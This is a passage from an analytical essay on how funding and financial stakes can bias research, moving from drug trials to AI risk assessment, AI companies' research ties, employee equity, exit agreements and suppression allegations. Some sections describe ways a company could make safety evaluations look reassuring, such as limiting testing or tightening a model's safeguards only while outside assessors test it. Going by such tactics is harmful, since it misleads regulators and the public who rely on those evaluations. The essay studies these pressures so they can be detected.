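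The choice of comparator and dose can also affect a drug's reported advantage. Suppose a new drug helps 50 of every 100 patients. Its established rival also helps 50 at the usual dose but 40 at a low dose, and a placebo helps 35. The company can truthfully report an advantage of 15 points, 10 points or none, depending on which comparison it runs. Hughes and colleagues found a placebo group in 45 percent of industry-funded trials and 23 percent of others. Industry-funded trials also relied more often on surrogate outcomes, such as blood pressure, which stand in for outcomes patients care about, such as avoiding a stroke. Companies can make these choices honestly and for good reasons. American regulators, for instance, recommend testing new antidepressants against both a placebo and the standard treatment.

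Selective publication can mislead readers even if every trial is flawless. Suppose a drug is exactly as good as its rival, but chance shifts each trial's estimate of its advantage with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A company that runs four trials has a 94 percent chance that at least one will favour its drug. If it publishes only the best result, the published advantage will average about 5 points, although the true advantage is zero.

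The people who ran those four trials did nothing wrong. Whether the company did depends on why the other three were not published. Researchers of all kinds are slower to write up disappointing results, but a company that withholds them while doctors rely on the favorable one is deceiving people. The consequences can be large. Governments stockpiled the flu drug Tamiflu after industry-funded trials indicated that it reduced serious complications. Cochrane reviewers later found that 60 percent of the patient data from the main treatment trials had never been published, and that the drug was less effective than the industry-funded trials had suggested.

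Spin enters at the last stage, when the results are written up. *Non-financial conflicts of interest in medicine* (Van Beersel Krejcikova, Korfitsen and colleagues, 2026) describes the EXCEL trial, which compared two treatments for a narrowed heart artery. Cardiologists insert stents, small tubes that hold the artery open, while surgeons bypass the blockage. After five years, the combined measure of deaths, strokes and heart attacks showed no difference between the treatments, but more of the stent patients had died. The manuscript played down the extra deaths, and the chair of the trial's surgical committee resigned during its submission to a journal.

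Van Beersel Krejcikova and colleagues use the case to show how loyalty to a specialty can influence interpretation. But the manufacturer of the stents had sponsored the trial, so money may have influenced the interpretation instead or as well. An author could also have sincerely thought that the combined measure deserved the emphasis, because the researchers had chosen it in advance as the trial's main outcome, with deaths from all causes as a secondary one.

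The frequency of spin is hard to estimate because it depends on how spin is defined. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* reports spin in 14 percent of cardiovascular trials whose main result was not statistically significant. It also cites a study that found spin in 57 percent of the abstracts of such trials in leading journals.

Some cases involve dishonesty. In 2001, an article on a GlaxoSmithKline trial presented paroxetine as effective and generally well tolerated in depressed adolescents. When other researchers reanalysed the raw data in 2015, they found that paroxetine worked no better than a placebo and could lead to self-injury and suicide. Hughes and colleagues say the company manipulated the data. Such cases attract the most attention, but the effect that Lundh and colleagues measured could exist without them.

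Payments to individual scientists are closer to the everyday idea of sycophancy. Medical Brief reports that Rosa Ahn and colleagues found a trial was more likely to be positive when its principal investigator had a financial tie to the industry. The odds ratio was 3.57 after they adjusted for who funded the trial. The ties may have influenced the investigators, but companies may also seek out investigators who already believe in their drugs or have a record of successful trials.

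### The case for sponsored trials

Hughes and colleagues suggest that the gap they found could arise because companies concentrate their money on drugs that looked promising in earlier trials. If companies test only drugs with a 70 percent chance of success, while universities test drugs with a 55 percent chance, the risk ratio is 1.27 without any bias. Because the two groups may be testing different drugs, Cochrane's figures don't establish that industry funding biases outcomes. Sismondo argues that this is the only possible conclusion, since other funding has no reason to skew results in a consistent direction. Oostrom's study is better evidence of bias because it holds the drugs constant.

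Sponsored trials are also better run in some respects. In Hughes and colleagues' sample, 47 percent of industry-funded trials were double-blind, compared with 25 percent of the rest. Among the trials they could check on the American government's public registry, 78 percent of industry-funded trials had posted results, compared with 41 percent of the others, perhaps partly because the law is stricter about new drugs. Doctors may even be too suspicious of industry funding. In a 2012 experiment that Hughes and colleagues describe, specialists in internal medicine read summaries of invented trials and rated the methods lower when a drug company was named as the funder, although the summaries were otherwise identical.

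Hughes and colleagues conclude that readers should judge a trial by its rigour and ignore who funded it. However, rigour does not capture everything that matters, and the Cochrane review found a gap that the usual checks of rigour could not explain. Good blinding makes a trial's answer more trustworthy, but it can't correct for a question chosen to favour the product or for trials that were never published.

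Another objection is that the funding effect varies between fields and sometimes disappears. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) combined studies that compared trials within the same meta-analysis, and therefore trials of similar treatments for similar conditions. It found no statistically significant link between commercial funding and the size of the reported benefit across 2,725 trials. Lundh, who led the Cochrane review, co-wrote the paper, so a wish to defend the industry is unlikely to explain the result.

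The two findings may be compatible. Comparing similar trials removes much of the advantage that companies get from picking better drugs or easier questions. Counting favourable verdicts can also exaggerate a small difference, because a slight increase in the measured benefit may make the verdict favourable in many borderline trials.

Nejstgaard and colleagues had also planned a separate analysis of studies that asked whether the funder was in a position to influence the trial. In these studies, trials with a high risk of such influence exaggerated the benefit of treatment by 12 percent on average. If an unbiased trial found that a treatment cut the odds of a bad outcome by 20 percent, a trial with this bias would report a cut of about 30 percent. Studies that looked only at where the money came from found no exaggeration. The comparison suggests that the funder's control over a trial matters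 more than the source of the money, but Nejstgaard and colleagues ask for confirmation because the result contradicts earlier work.

That confirmation may come from COMFIT, a larger project that pools data on 4,936 trials. In a preliminary analysis of about a fifth of the data, Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues report in *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials* that commercially funded trials exaggerated benefits by about 10 percent. The analysis examined funding rather than influence, so funding would matter after all if the full data show the same result.

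Results for particular kinds of treatment are also mixed. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions* found no link between industry funding and effect size in cardiovascular trials, but only 12 percent of its trials lacked industry funding, which left little to compare. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* found positive main results in 85 percent of industry-funded trials and 67 percent of others. The gap was smaller and not statistically significant both in trials against another treatment (14 points) and in those with a placebo or no comparator (9 points). The choice of comparator might explain part of the overall difference, but 37 trials without industry funding are too few to be sure.

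*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) examined the 600 most cited trials of those years. Of the 409 with industry funding, 89 percent reached conclusions that favoured the sponsor's product. This figure can't measure the effect of funding, because the study has no equivalent figure for independent trials and successful trials probably attract more citations. The comparison between types of industry funding is more informative. Conclusions favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of trials with only industry money and 80 percent of trials with mixed funding, which fits the idea that a sponsor's control over a trial matters.

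*Conclusions of clinical trials assessing monoclonal antibodies and sponsored by pharmaceutical industry* (2024) found that results favoured the drug in 81 percent of trials where the funder owned the data and the right to publish, and in 63 percent where it didn't. The sample was only 82 trials, so this gap could be due to chance. Readers often can't tell whether a funder had this kind of control, because authors disclose who paid more readily than what role the funder played. Of the 500 nutrition studies on meat surveyed in *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* (2026), 63 declared funding from the meat industry, but only three reported that the sponsor had played an active part in the design or analysis.

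### What carries over to AI risk assessment

The mechanisms found in biomedical research carry over to AI risk assessment more easily than the numbers do. For example, whether a model meaningfully helps a novice create a biological threat depends on what the novice would have used otherwise. Suppose novices succeed at a test task 10 percent of the time with textbooks, 25 percent with a search engine, 27 percent with last year's model and 30 percent with the new one. The new model then adds 20, 5 or 3 percentage points, depending on the comparison, and a company could defend any of the three. Comparing the new model with last year's also risks the drift that Vaughan described at NASA.

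The testers' effort in an AI safety test is comparable to the dose in a drug trial. A team with two days and basic tools will probably uncover less of what a model can do than specialists with two months. A weak test usually hurts a drug's sponsor, because it may miss a real benefit, but it helps an AI company whose model is being tested for safety. If a safeguard fails in 1 percent of attempts, a team that makes 50 attempts has a 60 percent chance of seeing no failure, while a team that makes 500 has a chance of less than 1 percent. A company could therefore produce reassuring results by limiting its testing, even if its staff reported everything they found.

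Selective publication and spin also have direct equivalents in AI development. A company decides which tests its system card describes, and AI has no established counterpart to registering trials in advance, medicine's partial remedy. If a company runs 40 tests and reports 30, outsiders can't tell whether the missing ten were duplicates, botched experiments or unfavorable results. Spin is easier to study. Independent readers could rate the results in a set of system cards with the conclusions removed, then check how often the published conclusions matched their ratings, much as medical researchers have done with trials.

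Oostrom's study would be much harder to repeat with AI developers. Oostrom could compare sponsors because several of them had tested the same two drugs. AI developers often test their own models with no outside trial for comparison, and an outsider who tests a model after release may face different safeguards or have less access than the company's staff. Without a comparison group, a high rate of reassuring verdicts is as ambiguous as Siena and colleagues' 89 percent. It could mean that the assessments are biased or that most of the models are safe enough to release.

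AI risk assessment also lacks an agreed endpoint like the one in antidepressant trials. Those trials usually count the patients whose score on a standard scale has fallen by at least half after about eight weeks. Without such an endpoint, an AI company has more freedom than a drug company to choose a favorable measure, and any resulting bias is harder to detect. Psychiatric trials showed a funding effect despite their standard scales, so the effect in AI could be larger, but no one can calculate its size from a risk ratio for drugs.

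The direction of the effect is also less certain than in medicine, because an AI company may advertise a skill, such as finding flaws in software, that also triggers costly safeguards. The pressure to reassure should be strongest in judgements that can only delay a release, such as whether the safeguards are good enough.

The medical evidence is also relevant to outside assessors, who may depend on an AI company for access and permission to publish even if it doesn't pay them. Nejstgaard and colleagues' 2023 results suggest that control matters more than payment. If so, a contract that let the assessor choose the tests and publish the results whatever they were would be more reassuring than a declaration that the assessor was unpaid.

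## Industry money and findings in AI research

AI papers name their funders less reliably than reports of medical trials do. Besides giving grants, companies employ many of the authors, own the most capable models and hold the records of how people use them. Several studies have counted these ties, but the counts don't show whether the ties change what researchers conclude about risk.

### How much of the research companies pay for

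Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, searched the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences for funders. Companies funded 0.6 percent of the papers in 1998, 4 percent in 2016, 11 percent in 2020 and 9 percent in 2022, the last year of data. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded about 10 percent of papers, governments and non-profits funded 51 percent, and the rest named no funder. These figures count companies of any size, although the paper's title mentions only Big Tech.

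These figures probably understate the companies' role. A paper by salaried company researchers may name no funder and so count as unfunded. Companies also publish some of their most influential work outside conferences, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4 report. Counting authors' employers gives a higher figure. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots. About 28 percent had at least one author from a company, and in 2024 the share was more than a third. But company staff wrote fewer than 3 percent of the papers without outside coauthors, so most of the field's dependence on companies comes from collaborations with universities.

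Industry-funded papers also get more attention. In Gnewuch and Ruas's data, the median industry-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers with no named funder. Their comparison of high-impact papers, which gives 12 percent for industry-funded papers and 4 and 2 percent for the other two groups, is unreliable because each percentage is the group's h-index divided by its number of papers. A group's h-index is the largest number h for which h of its papers have at least h citations each. Industry-funded papers therefore needed 570 citations to count as high-impact, while papers with public or non-profit funding needed 893. The measure also favours small groups, because doubling a group by adding similar papers raises its h-index but usually lowers the percentage.

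The results on insularity and recency are weaker still. Industry-funded papers cited one another about 2 percentage points more than the average paper cited them, but the other two groups cited their own papers at even higher rates relative to the average. The works that industry-funded papers cited were on average 4.8 years old, compared with 5.0 years for papers without a named funder. These results do not suggest that industry-funded research is insular. However, the citation counts suggest that if company money biased findings, the biased papers would reach more readers than their number implies.

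*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examines 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, selected using a language model and published by five AI companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. Only 4 percent of their AI papers dealt with high-risk uses and problems such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation, but the universities' share was just slightly higher, at 6 percent.

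The gap also varies by topic. Across all AI papers, the universities published 2.3 papers for every one from the companies. On misinformation the ratio was 53 to 8, which fits the idea that companies avoid embarrassing subjects. On persuasion, sycophancy and similar behaviour it was 16 to 6, close to the overall ratio, and on factual and coding errors it was nearly even. The companies also devoted a larger share of their papers to safety than the universities did, 16 percent compared with 12 percent. Strauss and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to commercial incentives and partly to a belief, common in these companies, that future AI could be catastrophic. That belief would push companies to publish more about danger, though perhaps about dangers that won't lead current customers to sue. The study compared the topics of the papers and did not examine their conclusions.

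### Control of the data

Technology companies have more control over research on their products than drug companies do. A drug company can pay for a favourable trial, but it can't stop a university from giving the drug to patients and recording what happens. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) argue that the technology companies whose products might need regulating also generate and own most of the data needed to study those products. The companies' staff work under non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish, so outsiders can't tell whether a published result was the company's first attempt or the first that came out well.

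Their examples come mostly from social media. In one study of the 2020 American election, run jointly by Meta and university researchers, people who stopped using the platform cast 2.6 percent fewer votes for Donald Trump. If leaving the platform had no effect, a difference that large would occur by chance about 1.5 percent of the time. But the researchers had tested many outcomes, and correcting for this raised the figure to 7.6 percent. That was above the usual 5 percent limit, so they did not count the difference as an effect. In an earlier study of the platform's benefits for well-being, Meta had used a limit of 10 percent, which this result would have met. The strict rule is the better one, and using it doesn't show bad faith. But a company that applies stricter rules to harms than to benefits will publish research that makes its product look better than it is, even if it reports each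 result accurately.

Meta also approved all the experimental designs in the election project. The project's appointed outside observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". It later emerged that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures that reduced harmful content while the study was running. Reviewers and editors hadn't known about them. An AI company could do something similar, deliberately or not, by tightening a model's safeguards during an outside assessment and relaxing them afterwards.

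Bak-Coleman and colleagues chose these cases to support an argument, so they don't show how common such cases are. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because anyone with an account can question a released chatbot thousands of times and publish the answers, whereas outsiders have rarely been able to probe a social network's algorithms directly. But outsiders often lack the most useful evidence for judging danger, such as logs of real misuse, internal incident reports, or a version of the model without safeguards. Strauss and colleagues add that companies that give university researchers access typically limit it tightly and require approval before publication.

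### Ties that authors don't mention

Readers can discount research for its funding only if they know about the funding. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) checked 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals against public records. It looked for authors who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received money from them, or collaborated with their employees within each journal's disclosure period of three to five years.

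Forty-nine percent of the papers had such a tie, but only 20 percent revealed one anywhere in the text. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 percent had a tie. If the 49 and 20 percent figures held in another field, about 36 of every 100 papers that revealed no tie would have one.

The most common tie was past collaboration with a company employee, which is weaker than taking a grant, so the 49 percent is not the share of papers whose authors took money. The figure is also too low as a count of ties, because public sources miss some company funding. Bak-Coleman and colleagues had fuller records for journal editors, who often post their CVs, and found that public sources revealed only 14 percent of the years in which a company had funded them.

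Industry ties were concentrated among prominent people. Only 21 percent of individual authors had ties, but almost all authors with six or more papers in these journals did. Ties were also present among 34 percent of the academic editors and about 30 percent of the reviewers whose names were public. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that only one paper in five had no author, editor or reviewer with industry ties, assuming that anonymous reviewers resemble the few who agreed to be named.

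Papers with industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms' own features behave. This pattern could arise if companies preferred research that blames users, if they supported researchers who were already interested in users, or if researchers who study users need more help from companies. The study couldn't separate these explanations, and it did not test whether authors with ties reached different findings on the same question.

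### The tobacco comparison

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compared technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's. From the 1950s, the tobacco industry funded health research through a council with distinguished scientific advisers. The people who controlled the money, often lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous or nicotine addictive. They preferred projects on other possible causes of disease, including one on whether keeping pet birds causes lung cancer.

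Abdalla and Abdalla examined technology companies' financial ties to computer science faculty at four leading North American universities. Of the 33 professors who had published on AI ethics and whose funding they could trace, 19 (58 percent) had received grants or awards from large technology companies. When they also counted student fellowships and past jobs, the number rose to 32 of 33 (97 percent). That figure leaves out 16 professors whose history was unknown. Counting those 16 as having no ties would lower the share to 65 percent.

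The paper's tables also weaken the suggestion that companies were courting ethicists. The share of professors with company grants was 58 percent both among those who wrote about AI ethics and among those working on AI of any kind. Companies seem to have funded prominent AI researchers, some of whom also wrote about ethics.

Abdalla and Abdalla also concede that they could not show that the companies meant to influence anyone, since the tobacco industry's motives became clear only when lawsuits forced it to release internal documents. They acknowledge that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and that they chose tobacco partly for the revulsion it provokes, which is a reason to be careful with the analogy. Unlike the study of passive-smoking reviews, *The Grey Hoodie Project* counted ties but did not examine conclusions, so it established little more than an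 opportunity for influence.

### What employees stand to gain

Shares matter more than grants to the people who write risk assessments inside a company. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) uses that price to value the shares tied to staff options and stock awards, as listed in the company's prospectus. Divided among about 5,300 employees, the pool comes to $43.9 million each. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) puts the average price staff pay to use their options at $2.91. Subtracting that lowers the figure by only $1 million per person.

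Individual holdings differ widely from the average, and some of the pool may belong to former employees. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million and 600 early employees hold more than $100 million. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*, puts the number of early employees with more than $100 million at 400 or more. Fore's later article, *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A*, gives a total gain for staff of $430 billion, nearly twice the prospectus-based figure. By any of these estimates, most employees have far more at stake in the share price than in their next salary review. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day and $88.30 on the second, so the average holder lost about $4.7 million on paper.

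Owning shares in an AI developer might lead a tester to understate risk. Suppose a tester holds $10 million in shares, and releasing a new model would raise their value by 10 percent unless it causes a disaster that makes them worthless. On money alone, the tester gains on average from a release if the chance of disaster is below about 9 percent. If company rules forbid a release above 5 percent, a tester who believes the risk is 7 percent has a financial reason to report 4 percent. The shares also give the tester a reason to fear disasters, but only up to the loss of $10 million, however many other people are hurt.

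This simple calculation exaggerates the pressure on any one person, since a single tester's report will rarely decide a release or move the share price. It also ignores conscience and reputation. The stake could have more influence on beliefs, as in Bénabou's model of collective denial, where people find bad news harder to accept the more they stand to lose from it. Selection could produce the same pattern, because people who thought the company was reckless may have turned down the job and the shares that came with it.

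Wealth can also make people freer to speak. Someone who has sold $10 million of shares can resign or annoy a manager without worrying about money. If holding shares discourages candour, people should become more candid after they sell. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), staff and directors other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. About 1.3 billion more of the company's shares become available for sale on four dates between 15 December and 2 February, and others follow over the next year. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which reduces their personal stake, though the value of the gifts will still depend on the share price.

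An anonymous survey could ask the same employees for their risk estimates before and after each of these dates and record who had sold shares. If the sellers' estimates rose and the others' did not, with no new evidence about the models, this would suggest that owning shares had lowered the sellers' estimates. But employees choose when to sell, and those who have become more worried may sell first. Companies can also use shares to enforce silence directly, as when OpenAI's exit agreements put departing employees' vested equity at risk if they refused to promise not to criticise the company.

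### Evaluators and donors

Outside evaluators usually hold no shares in the companies they assess, but they depend on those companies for access to models. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may wonder whether it will see the next model before release. Without making any threats, a company that has several evaluators to choose from and renews only those it finds easy to work with will tend to end up with accommodating ones, even if none of them ever changes a finding. Competition could also discourage leniency, since an evaluator known for it has little to offer governments or the press.

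Money from outside the industry can create the opposite pressure. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, have been among the main donors to AI safety groups. Both took the possibility of an AI catastrophe seriously before making most of those grants. A group that depended on such donors would weaken the case for its own funding if it concluded that the danger was small. The mechanism would be the same as collective sycophancy in a company, but it would favor overstating the risk rather than understating it. The two kinds of interest can overlap, since Tallinn also led an early investment round in Anthropic.

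Donors, like companies, can shift a field's published findings without changing any researcher's mind. In the earlier example of five honest researchers, a company that paid the two calmest for six studies each lowered the average published risk from 8 to 5 percent. If a worried donor instead pays for six studies each from the two most alarmed, whose estimates are 10 and 15 percent, the average rises to 11 percent. If both funders do this at once, the average returns to 8 percent, but the researcher who found 8 percent has written only one of the 25 studies. The public sees two well-funded camps, and the average stays at 8 percent only while their budgets match.

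Almost anyone's funding can be treated as grounds for suspicion. Abdalla and Abdalla point out that Google once dismissed a campaign group's criticism by saying that Oracle, a rival, was paying for it. Strauss and colleagues, who think fears of catastrophe get too much attention, had grants from three foundations. In both cases, the funding is a reason to check the argument, but it doesn't prove the argument wrong.

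### The missing study

No published study appears to have compared conclusions about AI risk by funding source. The closest work compares topics, citations or industry ties. Bosten and Kleinberg have released a dataset that others could use to check whether papers with company authors present their findings differently. They also suggest comparing researchers' output before and after joining a company.

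A study of conclusions about AI risk could borrow its design from medicine. Researchers would start with a narrow question, such as whether a particular model gives novices meaningful help in making a biological weapon, or how well its safeguards resist attack. They would collect every paper and report on it and match them by model, type of test and date. The date matters because a reassuring paper about last year's model and an alarming one about this year's may both be right.

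Researchers comparing the conclusions of papers with and without company ties would have to establish who funded each paper without relying on the authors' declarations. Suppose 70 percent of papers with company ties reach reassuring conclusions and 50 percent of the others do. If 36 percent of apparently independent papers have hidden ties, as in Bak-Coleman and colleagues' sample, comparing the apparently independent papers with those that declare ties would show a gap of about 13 points instead of 20.

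The next step is blinded coding, in which an assistant would remove names, employers, acknowledgements and any other wording that identifies the source. One pair of readers would see only the methods and results and rate how much danger they indicate. A second pair would rate the published conclusions on the same scale, with "inconclusive" as a separate answer, because a company and a worried donor may each treat uncertainty as support for its own view. Finally, readers would guess who had funded each paper, and accurate guesses would mean the blinding had failed.

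The main comparisons would separate different kinds of bias:

| Comparison | What a gap would suggest |
|---|---|
| Company papers on their own models and on rivals' models | A tilt towards the company's product, rather than optimism about AI in general |
| Published conclusions and blinded ratings of the same results | Spin in the writing |
| The same researchers before and after taking company money | Influence on individuals, if the evidence and methods stayed the same |
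| Donor-funded and publicly funded papers | A tilt towards alarm, or towards reassurance if the gap runs the other way |

The first comparison would be the most valuable because, like Oostrom's, it holds the product constant. But companies rarely publish risk assessments of each other's models, and they know their own models far better, so a difference between the assessments could result from that knowledge as well as from financial interest.

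A study of funding effects in AI research might also have too few papers to work with. If half of independent papers reached reassuring conclusions, detecting a funding effect as large as the one Cochrane found for drug efficacy would take roughly 200 papers in each group. Detecting an increase from 50 to 80 percent would take about 36 in each. Strauss and colleagues found 383 company papers on all aspects of safety and reliability over more than five years, so a study limited to one danger and closely matched models could probably detect only a large effect.

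Even a large study would miss whatever companies never publish. The National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023) describes how medical researchers have dealt with this problem. They have compared published papers with the fuller reports that companies gave to regulators, interviewed researchers and funders, and read internal documents released through lawsuits. AI researchers could similarly compare system cards with the internal test reports behind them, but only if a regulator or court obtained those reports or a company volunteered them.

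## Contracts, dismissals and testimony from inside AI companies

Courts and regulators have opened far fewer files from AI companies than from drug companies, so outsiders rely mostly on leaked contracts and testimony from people who left or were dismissed. Former employees may have a grievance that biases their accounts, and companies seldom give their full reasons for a dismissal, sometimes to protect the privacy of the people involved.

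### Google's ethics researchers and the review of sensitive papers

In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's AI ethics research team. They wrote a paper with academics outside the company while Google was building large language models for its own products. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* argued that ever larger language models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudices from their training text and produce fluent writing that readers mistake for understanding. In November a manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. She asked who had objected and why, and said that if Google would not meet her conditions she would agree a date to leave. On 2 December Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, and criticised an email she had sent to colleagues. Gebru says that Google fired her.

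Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had submitted the paper for internal review only a day before it was due and had ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. These are ordinary scientific objections, and they may have been right. But Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote that reviewers had checked his own papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. If Google held this paper to a stricter standard than others, its treatment of the paper could be biased even if the objections were sound. The authors published the paper in March 2021 despite Google's objections.

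By then Google had fired Mitchell too. The company said she had copied confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. Journalists reported at the time that she had used software to search her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Both accounts could be true, because an employee gathering evidence for a complaint can easily break rules on handling information.

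Google's review process is more informative than either departure. In December 2020, Reuters reported from internal documents that Google had added a check for papers on "sensitive topics", such as analysing faces or sorting people by race, gender or politics. Researchers had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams first. In at least three cases, reviewers asked authors not to show Google's technology in a negative light. One senior manager told researchers who had written a paper on recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but not to hide from real problems.

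Reuters compared a draft of that paper with the published version. The draft warned that recommendation systems can promote disinformation and political polarisation. The published version said the systems could promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content, and it no longer named the Google researchers. Reuters could not establish why. Another paper, on how language models can repeat personal data and copyrighted text, kept its technical findings, but its authors removed a discussion of the laws that such leaks might break.

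Google said that even harmless-looking projects increasingly raised legal, ethical and reputational issues. A company lawyer has a fair reason to strike out legal opinions written by computer scientists. The changes to the recommendation paper are harder to defend on those grounds, and they come close to meeting the working test for collective sycophancy, because the paper's stated risks changed apparently without new evidence. But its authors had stated the risks plainly before the review, so if the company pushed them into the change, that is censorship. It would become sycophancy if authors who had been through a few such reviews began to write the milder version unprompted.

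### Exit agreements at OpenAI and Anthropic

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from ever criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, meaning shares or similar rights they had already earned.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents, some signed by Altman, that let OpenAI cancel or restrict the equity. A chief executive may sign papers without reading every clause, so his signature doesn't prove he knew about the provision. Within a week, OpenAI removed the terms from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from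 their promises.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, had refused to sign. The New York Times put the equity he was risking at about $1.7 million, most of what he and his family owned, though he eventually kept it. An employee with the same stake who saw only a one-in-ten chance that OpenAI would enforce the clause would still lose $170,000 on average by refusing, which is a lot to give up for the freedom to make a criticism that might change nothing.

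OpenAI said it had never taken back any equity, but this is weak evidence of how many people the clause had silenced, because the threat of losing equity could keep people quiet without being carried out.

The agreements applied to departing employees, after they had finished writing assessments for the company. The direct effect of the agreements was legal secrecy, which kept the public from hearing views that colleagues might already have heard. The agreements could also have influenced current employees, if those who expected to leave one day avoided making enemies or putting criticism in writing. No document released so far shows that anyone did so.

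Anthropic had a milder version of the same practice. In July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged on the online forum LessWrong that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said that Anthropic had never tied the terms to vested equity, had begun removing them in June, and would not enforce old ones against people who wanted to raise safety concerns. He regretted that some agreements had been unclear about whether signers could mention the terms. Neel Nanda, a former employee whom Anthropic had by then released from his agreement, replied that it had explicitly forbidden him to disclose it.

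McCandlish admitted that the agreements existed only after another forum user had said so publicly. Anthropic presents itself as unusually concerned with safety, and its managers may have copied the clauses from standard employment forms without much thought. The clauses would still affect someone who signed them in the same way as if the managers had intended to hide something.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

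Twelve days after OpenAI released former employees from their non-disparagement agreements, 13 current and former staff of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. They wrote that AI companies know much more than the public about the dangers of their systems but have little obligation to share it. They also wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections are too weak because they cover illegal acts, and many of these dangers don't involve any.

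The signers asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and outside experts, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish employees who go public after other channels have failed. OpenAI answered that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and pointed out that it already had an anonymous hotline.

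The letter is partly a natural test of the exit agreements' effect. If fear of losing equity had silenced former employees, more of them should have spoken up once OpenAI removed the threat, and several did. But the Vox reports had drawn attention to the issue in those same weeks, and Kokotajlo had spoken out before OpenAI removed the threat, so it is impossible to say how many would have signed the letter had it remained.

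All four current OpenAI employees who signed withheld their names, but only two of the seven former employees did. This is weak evidence because the group is so small, but it fits the idea that depending on an employer makes speaking openly riskier.

Kokotajlo later alleged a more direct influence on research. He described a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI who wanted to publish on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could match people at most intellectual work (Fortune, 2024). He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune. His account resembles what Reuters documented at Google, but he provided no drafts for outsiders to compare.

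### Child-safety research at Meta

In September 2025, two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed research on harm to children in virtual reality. They were among six current and former employees who had given Congress internal documents. The group said that Meta's lawyers screened, edited and sometimes blocked sensitive studies, and that the screening became stricter after Frances Haugen, another former employee, leaked the company's research in 2021.

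The most serious allegation concerns an interview in Germany described by the Washington Post. A mother told Meta's researchers that she did not let her sons interact with strangers in virtual reality. Her teenage son then said that adults had sexually propositioned his brother, who was under ten. According to Sattizahn, a manager ordered the researchers to delete the recording and all written records of what the boy had said. The researchers' report mentioned parents' fear of such approaches but left out the boy's account.

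Meta called the allegations a few examples stitched together to fit a false narrative. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in virtual reality since the start of 2022, and that privacy law can require a company to delete data about children under 13. Both replies may be true, but the number of approved studies doesn't show how many others the lawyers blocked or what they cut from the approved ones. A privacy rule might explain why Meta deleted the recording, but the report could have included the allegation without identifying the family.

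Lawyers for American school districts made a related claim in court filings that became public that November. They said that Meta found in a 2020 project that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and that it then ended the project without publishing the findings. Meta said the study was flawed because people who already believed Facebook was harmful might report feeling better after quitting. That criticism is reasonable when participants know what they have given up. To judge whether it was Meta's real reason for ending the project, we would need to know whether the company also dropped equally flawed studies with flattering results.

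These claims concern social media and virtual reality, and no one has shown that Meta treats research on its AI models the same way. But they illustrate how a worrying observation can disappear between an interview and a report, even when the researchers recorded it honestly. Senior staff who read only the report would then give a sincere but mistaken assessment.

### Tom Cunningham and Ryan Beiermeister

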